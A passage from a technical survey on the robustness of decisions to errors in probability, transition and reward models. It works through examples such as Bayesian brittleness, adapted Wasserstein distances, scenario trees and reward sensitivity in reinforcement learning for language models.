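At n = 100, the mixture includes a 1% chance of 10,000, which moves the best estimate from 0 to 100 and raises the expected loss from 1/3 to about 990,000. As n grows, the mixture converges to the original distribution weakly and in total variation, yet the best estimate grows without limit. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is n, so checking it would reveal the problem. With squared error, regret is the squared gap between the estimate and the true mean, so at n = 100 the regret is 100² = 10,000.

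In *Robust Bayesian Choice*, Stanca (2023) credits this example to the statisticians Joseph Kadane and David Chuang. Their version, in *Stable Decision Problems* (1976), puts the extra weight on n instead of n², which moves the mean by only about 1. This shift does not shrink as n grows, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a million causes a regret of about 1. Squared-error loss is therefore unstable for every assumed distribution with a finite variance, if ω can be any real number.

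The instability arises because the loss has no upper limit, so an outcome can become more extreme faster than its probability shrinks. Kadane and Chuang show that confining ω to a closed, bounded range restores stability. This may help little in practice, because if the range runs from −10,000 to 10,000, a 1% chance of 10,000 still moves the estimate to 100.

Changing the loss function can help more. If the loss is |ω − a| instead, the best estimate is the median, and the 1% chance of 10,000 moves it only from 0 to 0.01. Keeping the old estimate gives a regret of about 0.00005. The expected loss still rises from 0.5 to about 100, so the analyst can use this model to choose a good estimate but not to budget for the loss.

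### Strong stability

Kadane and Chuang's idea of stability concerns regret. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, distinguish two versions of it.

- **Strong Stability I.** The modeller assumes a distribution P and picks any decision within ε of optimal for it. The true distributions Pₙ converge weakly to P. The decision's regret under Pₙ must go to zero as n grows and ε shrinks.
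- **Strong Stability II.** The assumed distribution may vary too. The modeller picks a decision within ε of optimal for Qₙ, and its regret under Pₙ must go to zero whenever Pₙ and Qₙ both converge weakly to P.

Version II implies version I, since Qₙ can equal P for every n, but version I does not always imply version II. Version II suits models solved by random simulation, because the distribution the simulation uses is an approximation that changes from run to run.

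Kadane and Chuang prove version II for any bounded loss that is continuous in the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions. The expected losses then converge uniformly across decisions, so twice the largest error goes to zero.

A bounded loss is not enough without continuity, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows. A bridge can carry 40 tonnes. A lorry weighs less than 40 tonnes with probability 0.3, exactly 40 with probability 0.4 and more than 40 with probability 0.3. The right choice is to let it cross if it weighs 40 tonnes or less and to divert it if it weighs more, and the wrong choice gives a loss of 1. The operator should therefore let the lorry cross, with an expected loss of 0.3. But if lorries recorded at 40 tonnes really weigh 40.001, the expected loss is 0.7 for crossing and 0.3 for diverting, so letting the lorry cross has a regret of 0.4. The jump in the loss at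 40 tonnes does not cause this problem when the probability of weighing exactly 40 is zero.

A decision problem can also be unstable when the loss grows no faster than the error. Suppose the loss is 1 per unit for an underestimate, but at most 1 for any overestimate. An analyst who is sure that ω = 0 estimates 0. If ω is really 2,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, that estimate has an expected loss of 2, while an estimate of 2,000 has an expected loss of less than 1. The regret is still above 1 if ω is two million with probability one in a million. Kadane and Chuang obtain stability for losses like this when the loss is at least a fixed amount per unit of error in both directions.

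In 1994 Gabriella Salinetti found a complete test for Strong Stability I. In Kadane and Srinivasan's version, the modeller already has some data, and each value of ω has a likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of those data if that value is true. Loss times likelihood must be continuous and bounded in ω for each decision, and the loss must be lower semicontinuous in ω and the decision together. The problem then has Strong Stability I exactly when, for every sequence Pₙ converging weakly to P and every ε > 0, one can choose ε-optimal decisions for the Pₙ that all lie in some bounded region.

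The bounded region ensures that the optimal value under Pₙ converges to the optimal value under P, as in the theorem on epi-convergence. The expected loss of the modeller's decision also converges, because loss times likelihood is bounded and continuous. The regret therefore goes to zero.

The effect of a small change in the prior depends heavily on the likelihood. Suppose the analyst has measured ω with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and the reading was 0. That reading is about e^50,000,000 times less likely if ω is 10,000 than if ω is 0, so adding a 1% prior chance of 10,000 no longer visibly affects the best estimate. But this relies on the normal distribution being accurate 10,000 standard deviations from its mean. If the instrument rounds to the nearest 0.1 and has a 0.1% chance of sticking at 0 whatever ω is, the same addition moves the best estimate to about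 2.9. Kadane and Chuang see no reason to suppose that people know the likelihood better than the prior.

Stability is easier to obtain if the modeller can rule out some errors. Kadane and Srinivasan give conditions for several restricted classes, including one in which the true density must lie between fixed bounds. If the true density in the analyst's problem is everywhere between half and twice the assumed density, the true mean lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and the regret is at most 1/9. But this restriction also assumes that no outcome can fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

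### Continuity of the value, and how to observe it

Stanca starts from the optimal value instead of regret. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. A decision-maker chooses from a set of acts to maximise expected utility, which is minus the expected loss. Preferences are robust if the optimal value converges whenever the assumed distributions converge weakly. They are strongly robust if near-optimal acts also converge to an optimal act.

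Preferences are robust if the available acts are bounded and continuous and form a compact set, where the distance between two acts is the largest gap between their consequences in any state. If there is also only one optimal act, preferences are strongly robust. Berge's theorem follows the same pattern. The result does not cover the analyst's squared-error problem because its losses are unbounded.

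Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility divides their wealth between a safe asset that pays 1/3 and a risky asset whose payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Stanca calculates that the best share for the risky asset is about 71.6%. If the investor adds a 1% chance that the risky asset pays exactly 1, the best share rises to about 72.6%. The change is small because the payoff cannot exceed 1 and the share cannot exceed 100%.

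Economists prefer to define such properties by choices they can observe, but nobody can observe what a person would have chosen with slightly different beliefs. Stanca therefore keeps the beliefs fixed and changes the acts. In the example, the altered asset pays the usual amount in most states and 1 in the best ones. For an investor with 71.6% in the asset, paying 1 whenever the return would have exceeded 0.875 has the same effect on expected utility as the extra 1% chance.

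Stanca proves that a suitable alteration exists for every act and every nearby belief, and that the states it affects become less probable as the belief approaches the original. Preferences are robust exactly when, for every such sequence of altered problems, some sequence of near-optimal choices has a subsequence that converges to an optimal act of the original problem. Because this condition involves infinitely many choices, an experiment can only approximate it. The observer also has to know the person's beliefs and utility to design the alterations. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining robustness in terms of choice than for measuring it.

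### When a measurement comes before the decision

A decision-maker who receives a measurement before acting has to choose a rule that assigns an action to every possible reading. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, study the effect of a wrong prior distribution of the state when the decision-maker knows how the measuring device works.

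Weak convergence is no longer enough, even with a bounded, continuous loss. In one example, the state is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, the loss is squared error, and the device reports only whether the state is below 1/2. It never is, so the report carries no information. The best estimate is 3/4 and the expected loss is 1/16. If the lower state is 0.499 instead, the report reveals the state exactly and the expected loss is 0.

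A designer who assumes 0.499 also chooses a bad rule. When the report is "not below 1/2", the rule estimates 1. If the lower state is really 1/2, the device always makes that report, and the expected loss is 1/8. The regret is therefore 1/16, no matter how close the assumed state is to 1/2.

Total variation avoids the problem if the loss is bounded. Passing two priors through the same device leaves their total variation distance unchanged, so the bound of 2Bt still holds for the best rule. Kara and Yüksel state a regret bound that is twice as large. In the example, the bound is not reassuring, because 0.499 and 0.5 count as different outcomes, so t is 0.5.

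Weak convergence is again enough if the device's readings for nearby states have distributions that are close in total variation. A device that adds normally distributed noise to the state meets this condition. If the loss is also bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact, both the optimal value and the regret vary continuously.

Suppose the device in the example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 before it compares the state with 1/2. The expected loss is then about 0.040 when the lower state is 0.499 and 0.042 when it is 0.5.

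These results matter when a model's input distribution is estimated from data. As records accumulate, the distribution of recorded values converges weakly to the true distribution with probability 1, but it generally does not converge in total variation. For a continuous quantity, the probability that the next value equals one already recorded is 1 under the recorded distribution and 0 under the true one, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however many records there are.

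The sensor from another of Kara and Yüksel's examples shows the harm this can do. The state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Half the time the sensor transmits the true state, and half the time it transmits a random number from the same distribution, without indicating which. A designer who uses the recorded states as the prior will trust a reading that exactly matches a past state and treat every other reading as noise. The designer expects a loss of about 1/24. But new states never exactly match old ones, so the designer ends up ignoring every reading, and the loss is about 1/12. The best rule has a loss of 1/16, so the regret is about 1/48, and more data doesn't reduce it.

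The designer can avoid this by smoothing the records into a density. If the true distribution has a density, suitable smoothed estimates converge to it in total variation. Kara and Yüksel also prove that the raw records suffice when the device responds gradually, or when the designer chooses from a limited enough class of rules. They extend several of these results to decisions made over time.

### Bayesian brittleness

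In Bayesian inference, a modeller multiplies the prior probability of each candidate explanation by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, which is often the input to a decision. Kara and Yüksel take the likelihood as known, but it can be wrong too.

With few possible outcomes, small errors usually do little harm. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, imagine a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the odd coin is

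1 / (1 + 101/2¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

If the other coins really land heads only 49% of the time, the correct answer is 0.93.

Precise measurements of a continuous quantity can lead to the opposite result. In another example from Owhadi and colleagues, a modeller wants to estimate the mean of the distribution of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and the only reading is 0.5. The model contains a candidate distribution for every θ between 0 and 1, all equally likely at first. The candidates concentrate near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

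Suppose we reduce the density of every candidate with θ below 0.999 to a billionth in a narrow gap around 0.5. If the gap is a millionth wide, no event's probability changes by more than about a millionth. But if the reading is precise enough to lie wholly within the gap, only candidates with θ of at least 0.999 can plausibly explain it, so the posterior estimate jumps to almost 1. A similar change would move the estimate to almost 0.

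Total variation limits differences between probabilities, but Bayes' rule depends on their ratios. A very precise reading has a tiny probability under every candidate, so a tiny error can remove nearly all of it. The general theorem covers any model in which the probability of a region goes to zero as the region shrinks, uniformly across candidates. For any permitted error in total variation or Prokhorov distance, however small, and any number of readings, errors of that size can move the posterior estimate across the quantity's whole range in the original model if the readings are precise enough.

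Describing the prior in more detail does not remove the problem. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) suppose that the modeller specifies the joint distribution of the first k moments (the averages of X, X², …, Xᵏ). The possible posterior estimates of the mean still spread towards the full range from 0 to 1 as the readings become more precise.

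The required precision can be extreme, though. For a single reading accurate to within δ, and a uniform prior on the moments, Owhadi and colleagues prove that the highest possible posterior estimate is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

With k = 1, the formula guarantees an estimate as high as 0.9 when δ is about a millionth. With k = 5, it does so only when δ is about 10⁻²³, which no instrument could achieve. The formula is a lower bound, so brittleness may occur at larger values of δ, but it doesn't prove that brittleness affects ordinary measurements.

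### Replies to the brittleness results

One objection is that the altered model depends on the data, since the gap surrounds the reading that arrived. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst cases in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so anyone who objects to that dependence must give up the whole method. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a worst-case guarantee. But if the gap had been in the model before the reading arrived, the chance of a reading inside it would have been less than one in a million.

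The bound of 2Bt also applies to rules that assign a decision to every possible dataset, so the regret averaged over datasets is small if the assumed joint distribution of the unknown and the data is close to the true one in total variation. Brittle conclusions can then occur only for datasets that are improbable or where little is at stake. The bound weakens as data accumulate, because errors in the assumed distribution of each reading can add up. With an error of 0.001 per reading, 1,000 readings can leave no useful bound.

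Owhadi and colleagues accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness, and they also consider how posteriors vary across datasets. They find another sensitivity when the prior excludes the true distribution. Moving a tiny share of the prior's weight close to the true distribution can then change where the posterior ends up after enough data. This sensitivity seems more like an advantage, because the added weight lets the data correct the model.

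Critics can also object that the altered candidates make the observed data absurdly improbable. To meet this, Owhadi and colleagues require every candidate to agree with a reference distribution about the probability of each reading to within a factor γ. In their example, the modeller wants the probability that a quantity between 0 and 1 is at least 3/4, and knows only that the prior average of its mean is 3/8. Before any data, the estimate can be at most 1/2. After n very precise readings it can be as high as

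1 / (1 + γ^(−2n)).

If γ is exactly 1, all candidates explain the data equally well, so the estimate is stable but the modeller learns nothing. If γ is 1.01, the upper limit is 0.88 after 100 readings and 0.99995 after 500. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. The calculation assumes that the errors in all readings favour the same conclusion, which is possible if they share a cause but unlikely if they are unrelated.

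Requiring a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, doesn't necessarily exclude the troublesome alterations. In the example with the gap, the divergence of the altered candidates from the originals is less than 0.00002, because the ratio is extreme only where there is hardly any probability. Owhadi and colleagues add that discrete data can't establish closeness in this sense and that the sensitivity of posterior estimates grows without limit as data accumulate.

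They leave open what condition would guarantee stability, but suggest that it would depend on how well the modeller knows the probability of the data. As a practical precaution, the modeller shouldn't use more decimal places than the model of the measurements can support. For example, a reading recorded to the nearest 0.1 might have a probability of about 0.1, so a model error of 0.001 would change its likelihood by only 1%.

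### Heavy tails

Many models use a normal distribution because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, the probability of an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion. Owhadi and colleagues point out that it can be as high as 1 in 36 for other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. Such an extreme case would soon show up in the data, but moderately heavier tails on a distribution that looks normal in the middle might not.

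The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this matters for climate policy. Nobody knows the spread of possible climate damage exactly, and averaging normal distributions with different spreads can produce a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Catastrophic outcomes may then dominate the expected loss or even make it infinite.

Suppose the loss is eᶻ. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected loss is 1.65. If z has a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the expected loss is infinite. Capping z at 20 gives an expected loss of about 1,900, and capping it at 30 gives about 5 million. Because z exceeds 20 with a probability of only about three in a million, ordinary data can't determine the cap that the expected loss depends on.

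Stanca reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that heavier tails can make a decision more robust. An investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, with utility x − x⁴, which penalises extreme outcomes. Stanca compares a normal distribution of returns with a heavier-tailed t-distribution, chosen so that the best portfolio under each has the same expected utility, 0.1637. The investor puts 12.1% in the risky asset under the normal distribution and 11.8% under the t-distribution. By Stanca's measure of sensitivity, the decision is slightly more robust under the t-distribution at all three sizes of error tested, mainly because the investor takes less risk.

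The measure is the most that the chosen portfolio's expected utility can rise when the distribution changes within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence. With this utility function, the largest possible fall is infinite under both distributions, because the penalty grows so fast that moving a tiny probability far into the tail can lower expected utility without limit. The measure counts only rises, so the ranking gives no protection against the catastrophes that concerned Weitzman.

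Stanca also derives a similar ranking for climate policy, under a condition on how much the variances differ. The expected-utility formula used there holds when future consumption is normally distributed, so the result concerns larger variance rather than heavier tails. The two arguments are compatible, because heavy tails can lead to more cautious decisions that are less sensitive to some errors, and still leave the expected loss extremely sensitive to outcomes that almost never occur.

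### Diagnostics

James Watson and Chris Holmes (2016), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review ways to check whether a decision is sensitive to an error in the distribution it relies on. A simple start is to plot the distribution of losses for each serious option and compare the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For the shop at p = 0.49, an order of 100 has an expected cost of 49, and an order of 150 costs 50. But over the worst 10% of cases, the order of 100 costs an average of 100, while the order of 150 still costs 50. The order of 100 has a slightly lower expected cost but is much more exposed to a mistake about p.

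Another check is to find the most harmful distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed one. Multiplying each outcome's probability by e^(λ × loss) and rescaling gives this distribution, with a larger λ for a larger divergence. For an order of 100, this shifts probability towards high demand. A divergence of 0.0002 raises p to 0.5, where the order loses its advantage. When the shop estimates p from n past weeks, the divergence between the estimate and the truth averages about 1/(2n). For 100 weeks this is 0.005, so the order is sensitive to errors far smaller than the shop should expect.

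Worst cases can be too pessimistic, so Watson and Holmes also consider distributions drawn at random around the assumed one. If the shop draws values of p with a spread that reflects 100 weeks of records, 100 is the best order in about 58% of the draws and 200 in the other 42%. The shop should also calculate the regret in each draw, since the wrong order may cost little even if the best order changes often.

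None of these checks will find an outcome to which the model gives zero probability. Reweighting can't make it possible, and adding it would make the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed distribution infinite. The analyst who assumes that ω lies between −1 and 1 would not discover the effect of a 1% chance of 10,000 this way. The modeller has to add such outcomes by hand, with a small probability and a size that an expert considers possible, and solve the problem again.

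## Testing models with decisions taken in sequence

When decisions are taken in sequence, each can use the information that has arrived so far. A model of such a problem has to describe what the decision-maker will know at each point, as well as what might happen. Two models can give almost the same probabilities to almost the same outcomes and still differ completely in what the decision-maker knows, and their optimal values can then be far apart.

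### Selling now or later

The price of an asset is 100 today, and tomorrow it will be 150 or 50 with equal probability. The owner can sell today or tomorrow and wants to maximise the expected payoff. Both choices have an expected payoff of 100, so the optimal value is 100.

Now suppose that today's price is 100 + ε if tomorrow's will be 150, and 100 − ε if tomorrow's will be 50. An owner who understands this waits after seeing 100 + ε and sells at once after seeing 100 − ε. The expected payoff is

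½ · 150 + ½ · (100 − ε) = 125 − ε/2.

At ε = 0.01 this is 124.995. It stays close to 125 however small ε is, then drops to 100 when ε reaches zero.

The Prokhorov and Wasserstein distances between the two models are tiny, because if we pair the two rising paths and the two falling paths, each pair differs by ε today and not at all tomorrow. The payoff from a fixed plan such as "wait" is the same in both models. But the owner can choose differently before a rise than before a fall only if ε is positive. The value jumps because the set of available plans suddenly grows, as it can when upper hemicontinuity fails.

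The regret depends on which mistake the owner makes. An owner who ignores a price movement that predicts tomorrow's price gives up about 25. An owner who relies on a movement that does not exist expects 125 but has no regret, because every plan yields 100 on average.

The jump also requires the owner to read the signal exactly. Suppose ordinary trading also moves today's price by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a price above 100 then means a 54% chance of a rise, and the optimal expected payoff is only about 102. The advantage disappears gradually as ε shrinks.

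Total variation does distinguish the two models, and if payoffs are bounded, the earlier bound on regret holds here too. But total variation is also at its maximum when both prices are 0.01 higher than assumed, an error that hardly matters to the owner. A better distance would be small when prices are slightly wrong but would still distinguish models that differ in information.

Examples like this are common. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *All Adapted Topologies Are Equal*, point out that, under weak convergence, processes whose whole future is known after the first period come arbitrarily close to any process. One can construct them by encoding the future in distant decimal places of the first value.

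### Matching two processes without looking ahead

The adapted Wasserstein distance, also called the nested distance, takes information into account. Georg Pflug introduced it for decision problems in 2009 and developed it with Alois Pichler. Like the ordinary Wasserstein distance, it is the smallest average distance between matched paths, but restricts how we may match them. For two periods, the calculation has four steps.

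1. Match today's values in one process with today's values in the other, using only what is known today.
2. For each matched pair, find the distribution of tomorrow's value given today's in each process, and compute the ordinary Wasserstein distance between these two distributions.
3. Add the distance between today's two values, and average the total over all matched pairs.
4. Choose the matching in step 1 that makes this average smallest.

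In the owner's problem, we have to match today's price of 100 with 100 + ε half the time and with 100 − ε the other half. After 100, tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 150 or 50. After 100 + ε, it is certainly 150. To turn one of these distributions into the other, we move half the probability by 100, so the distance between them is 50. The distance is also 50 for 100 − ε. Adding the difference of ε between today's prices gives an adapted distance of 50 + ε, whereas the ordinary distance is ε.

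The ordinary matching gives a low figure because it pairs 100 with 100 + ε only when tomorrow's price will be 150, so it uses tomorrow's price to choose today's partner. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*, write that this "almost seems like cheating". An allowed matching must be *bi-causal*, meaning that, given one process's history up to any date, its partner's history up to that date doesn't depend on the first process's future, and the same holds with the two processes swapped. With more than two periods, we compute the distance backwards from the last period, adding at each date the distance still to come.

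This rule lets a decision-maker copy a strategy from one process to the other. Suppose an owner faces process X and knows a good selling rule for process Y. As X unfolds, the owner can generate a matching path of Y, drawing lots where the matching is random, and apply the selling rule to that path. This is possible because Y's value today doesn't depend on X's future. The payoff is the price on the day of sale, so on average it falls short of the payoff under Y by at most the distance between the matched paths. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged, so the optimal values differ by at most the adapted distance. In the example they differ by about 25, and the bound is about 50.

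The adapted distance is small when today's price is only a weak signal. For example, if the chance of a rise is 51% after 100 + ε and 49% after 100 − ε, the distance in step 2 falls to 1 and the adapted distance is 1 + ε. The owner then waits after 100 + ε, expecting 101, and sells after 100 − ε, for an average of about 100.5.

Similar bounds hold for many other problems. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (2025) gives the general form, in which the optimal value changes by at most a constant times the adapted distance between the two processes. The constant depends on the problem, including any limits on the strategies and the steepness of the utility function, but not on the processes.

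A bound on the value does not cover someone who keeps the old strategy. In their paper on finance, Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues consider both cases for a trader who hedges a future payment by buying and selling an asset. If the trader learns the true model and adjusts, the expected shortfall rises by at most a multiple of the adapted distance. If the trader keeps to the original plan, the bound has an additional term and holds only if the planned holdings change at most in proportion to changes in past prices. The owner's rule of waiting above 100 and selling below it does not meet this condition.

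### Other definitions of the same closeness

Several researchers had reached the same idea by other routes. David Aldous compared *prediction processes*, which record how the forecast of the whole path changes over time. His extended weak convergence requires both the paths and these forecasts to converge. In the owner's problem the forecasts don't converge, because today's forecast is an even chance of 150 or 50 in one model and a certainty in the other. The economist Martin Hellwig, studying the stability of economic equilibria, defined an *information topology*, which compares the joint distribution of the history so far and the forecast of the future at every date.

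Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove that these definitions agree when there are finitely many periods. If the distance between values is bounded, a sequence of processes that converges in Aldous's sense, in Hellwig's sense or in the adapted Wasserstein distance converges in all three. This happens exactly when the optimal value converges in every stopping problem (a choice of when to stop) whose reward is bounded, continuous and dependent only on the past. A modeller can therefore check whichever definition is easiest. No weaker kind of convergence would make the optimal value continuous in all these stopping problems, but a particular problem may need less. If the owner had to fix the day of sale in advance, for example, weak convergence would be enough for bounded prices.

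*The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous Time* (Bartl, Beiglböck and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to processes that can change at any moment. The strict matching rule is too demanding for these processes. For example, a random walk with tiny steps is a standard approximation to Brownian motion, which moves continuously, but the only bi-causal way to match them is to pair them independently. Bartl and colleagues therefore allow information to arrive up to ε earlier or later and add ε to the distance. Random walks then converge to Brownian motion, and the definitions agree again once each is put in a suitable form.

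For stopping problems, the agreement requires the limiting process to have continuous paths. When prices jump, learning the direction slightly earlier can be worth a lot. Suppose a price stays at 100 until noon, then jumps to 150 or 50 with equal probability. An owner who learns the direction at the moment of the jump expects 100, while one who learns it a second earlier expects 125, because they can sell at 100 if the price is about to fall.

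### Learning the process from records

Raw data can produce the same false foresight. Suppose the owner has precise records of 1,000 past pairs of prices. The first price in each pair was spread evenly between 99 and 101, and the second was 150 or 50 with equal probability, whatever the first had been. Each first price occurs only once in the records, so it is followed by only one second price. Software that treats the records as the model will wait after every first price that came before 150 and sell after the others. It will report an expected payoff of about 125, even if it is given more records. The true optimum is 100.25, from selling whenever the first price is above 100.

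Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance*, correct this by rounding each value to the middle of a band before counting. For one quantity over two periods, the number of bands is the cube root of the number of records, so 1,000 records give ten bands. Each band of first prices then contains about 100 records whose second prices vary, and the reported payoff falls to about 102. Backhoff and colleagues prove that, for processes with bounded values, the rounded records converge to the true process in the adapted distance with probability 1.

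The convergence can be very slow. If the forecast changes at most in proportion to the history, the average error for one quantity over T periods shrinks at least as fast as

(number of records)^(−1/(T + 1)).

Over twelve months, halving this guaranteed error takes 8,192 (2¹³) times as many yearly histories. Backhoff and colleagues show that the error falls much faster as histories are added when the next value depends only on the current one, so a modeller who can justify that assumption needs far less data.

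### Multistage programs and scenario trees

In a multistage stochastic program, the decision-maker chooses at several stages as uncertain quantities become known. A reservoir operator, for example, decides each month how much water to release after seeing the rainfall so far. Modellers usually make such a problem solvable by replacing the rainfall process with a scenario tree, in which two paths are identical until the observed rainfall differs.

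If the modeller chooses the tree only for its closeness in ordinary Wasserstein distance, all the paths may separate at the first branching. The operator in the model then knows the rest of the year's rain after one month, and the model's optimal cost is too low. *Forward-Backward Quantization of Scenario Processes in Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization* (2025) cites Pflug's result that the error from using a tree is at most proportional to the nested distance. The ordinary distance is only a lower bound on the nested one, so a small value doesn't guarantee a small error. Finding the tree that minimises the nested distance is intractable, so the paper minimises upper bounds on that distance instead. *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* (2026) derives further bounds for scenario trees and works out how they should branch.

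In *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2026, first version 2025), Yang, Chen and Xu avoid the nested distance by assuming more about the process. They separate uncertainty in the outside environment, which may depend on its history, from uncertainty within the system, which is independent from stage to stage. For a power company, wind speed is part of the environment and battery charging losses are part of the system. The company can then see which kind of uncertainty its plan is more sensitive to.

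For errors within the system, Yang and colleagues bound the change in both the optimal value and the set of optimal decisions by ordinary Wasserstein distances at each stage. For errors about the environment, they obtain similar bounds if the distribution of the next outcome changes at most in proportion to changes in the history. The owner's problem shows why they need this condition. When today's price rises from 100 − ε to 100 + ε, tomorrow's price, which is certain given today's, rises from 50 to 150. The change in tomorrow's price is 50/ε times the change in today's. This ratio is 5,000 at ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no single constant bounds it for all the models in the sequence.

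*Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* similarly bounds the adapted distance by total variation and ordinary Wasserstein distances when the distributions are smooth. In both cases, the modeller needs a reason to believe that small differences in the past change the forecast only slightly.

### When the transition model is wrong

Many decisions change what happens next, unlike the owner's decision, which did not affect the price. A transition model gives the distribution of the next state for each current state and action. A policy prescribes an action for each state. Its total cost is usually discounted, so that a cost in period k counts βᵏ times as much as a cost now, with β below 1.

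Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, ask whether the optimal cost converges as the assumed transition model approaches the true one, and whether the regret from using the policy designed for the wrong model goes to zero. The table gives their sufficient conditions. Setwise convergence means that the expectation of every bounded measurable function converges, continuous or not, so it is stricter than weak convergence and looser than convergence in total variation.

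| Convergence of the transition model | What the controller sees | Optimal cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Exact state | Converges | Goes to zero if the policy is optimal from every starting state |
| Setwise | Exact state | Converges | Goes to zero if the policy is optimal from every starting state |
| Weak | A measurement whose distribution changes gradually with the state, in total variation | Converges | Goes to zero |
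| Total variation | Exact state or a measurement | Converges | Goes to zero |

Every row assumes a bounded, continuous cost, a compact set of actions, and transitions that are continuous in the relevant sense. The convergence must also hold when the action changes along the sequence and, in the weak case, when the state changes too. Convergence for each fixed action is not enough, even in total variation.

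To show this, Kara and Yüksel let the action u be a number from 0 to 1. In the nth assumed model, the next state is uniformly distributed between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For every u below 1, uⁿ goes to zero as n grows, so in the true model the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The cost is lowest in the middle of the range from 0.37 to 1.37. In the nth model, the action e^(−1/n) makes uⁿ equal to 0.37 and gives an average cost of 1.1 per period. In the true model, the lowest average cost is 1.42. The gap between the two costs persists because the chosen action moves towards 1 as n grows.

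The regret in this example is zero because every action below 1 has the same effect in the true system. But if the designer also had a safe option that cost 1.2 in every period, the wrong model would lead them to reject it, and their regret would be about 0.22 per period.

Discontinuities in the transitions cause a different failure. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the true state moves at random between 1 and −1, and the controller incurs no cost if it chooses the action, 1 or −1, that matches the state. In the assumed model, the state lands at 0.999 or −0.999 instead. From any state other than 1 and −1, the system moves to 0 and stays there, and both actions at 0 cost 1 per period. With β = 0.9, the optimal cost is about 8.1 in the assumed model and zero in the true one.

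The regret may not converge even when the optimal cost does. Suppose the true system always moves to state 1, but the assumed model, starting from 0, moves between states slightly above and slightly below 1 and never reaches 1. A policy can be optimal for the model from that starting state even if it prescribes an action that costs 3 at state 1. In the true system, this policy incurs a cost of 3 in every period after the first, although the optimal cost is zero. Requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state excludes such prescriptions. A designer should therefore check what a policy does in states that the model never visits, since a slightly different system may remain in one of them.

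If measurements respond gradually to the state, small errors in the transitions have a small effect on the cost of every policy, including one designed for the wrong model. The same condition helped with wrong priors.

For total variation, we can bound the size of the regret. If each transition distribution is within t of the truth, the distributions of the whole history up to period k differ by at most kt. With costs between 0 and B, the expected cost in period k is therefore wrong by at most Bkt. Adding up the discounted errors and doubling the result gives

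regret ≤ 2Bt · β/(1 − β)².

Kara and Yüksel's own bound is twice as large. With B = 1 and t = 0.001, the formula gives 0.18 when β = 0.9, where the total cost could be as high as 10. At β = 0.99 it gives 19.8 out of a possible 100. At β = 0.999 it gives 1,998, which exceeds the highest possible cost of 1,000 and so guarantees nothing. The transition model therefore has to be more accurate when the distant future matters more.

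The source of the error determines which row of the table applies. If a vehicle moves without randomness and its equation of motion is slightly wrong, we can rely only on weak convergence. If random disturbances with a smooth density affect the motion, a small error in the equation can also be small in total variation. Pradhan and Yüksel (2022) study continuous-time systems in which noise acts in every direction in *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control to Approximate Diffusion Models*. Under regularity conditions, they prove that the optimal cost converges and the regret goes to zero for several ways of adding up costs, including discounted totals and long-run averages.

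### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed. The designer chooses the reward and may get it slightly wrong. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward and applies the analysis mainly to language models. For these models, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

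Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after taking action a in state s, with future rewards discounted by γ per step. If no reward changes by more than δ, Q changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy is less stable because, like other optimal decisions, it can jump where two actions tie, though it changes continuously where the best action is unique.

To prove that ties cause jumps, Xu adds a small amount ε to Q for one of the tied actions, then computes the reward that would produce the new Q. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. The policy still jumps if it chooses at random among tied actions, because when m actions tie, the change raises the probability of one of them from 1/m to 1.

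A jump of this kind loses little true reward. Every policy's total reward is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most twice that. But Xu argues that a language model's behaviour matters in its own right, because people read and use the text. Two answers can earn the same reward even if one follows the user's instructions and the other ignores them. If the reward leaves out something users care about, δ is no longer small and the bound no longer guarantees small regret.

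An entropy bonus makes the policy continuous. The designer adds α times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The optimal policy then has the softmax form

probability of a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α),

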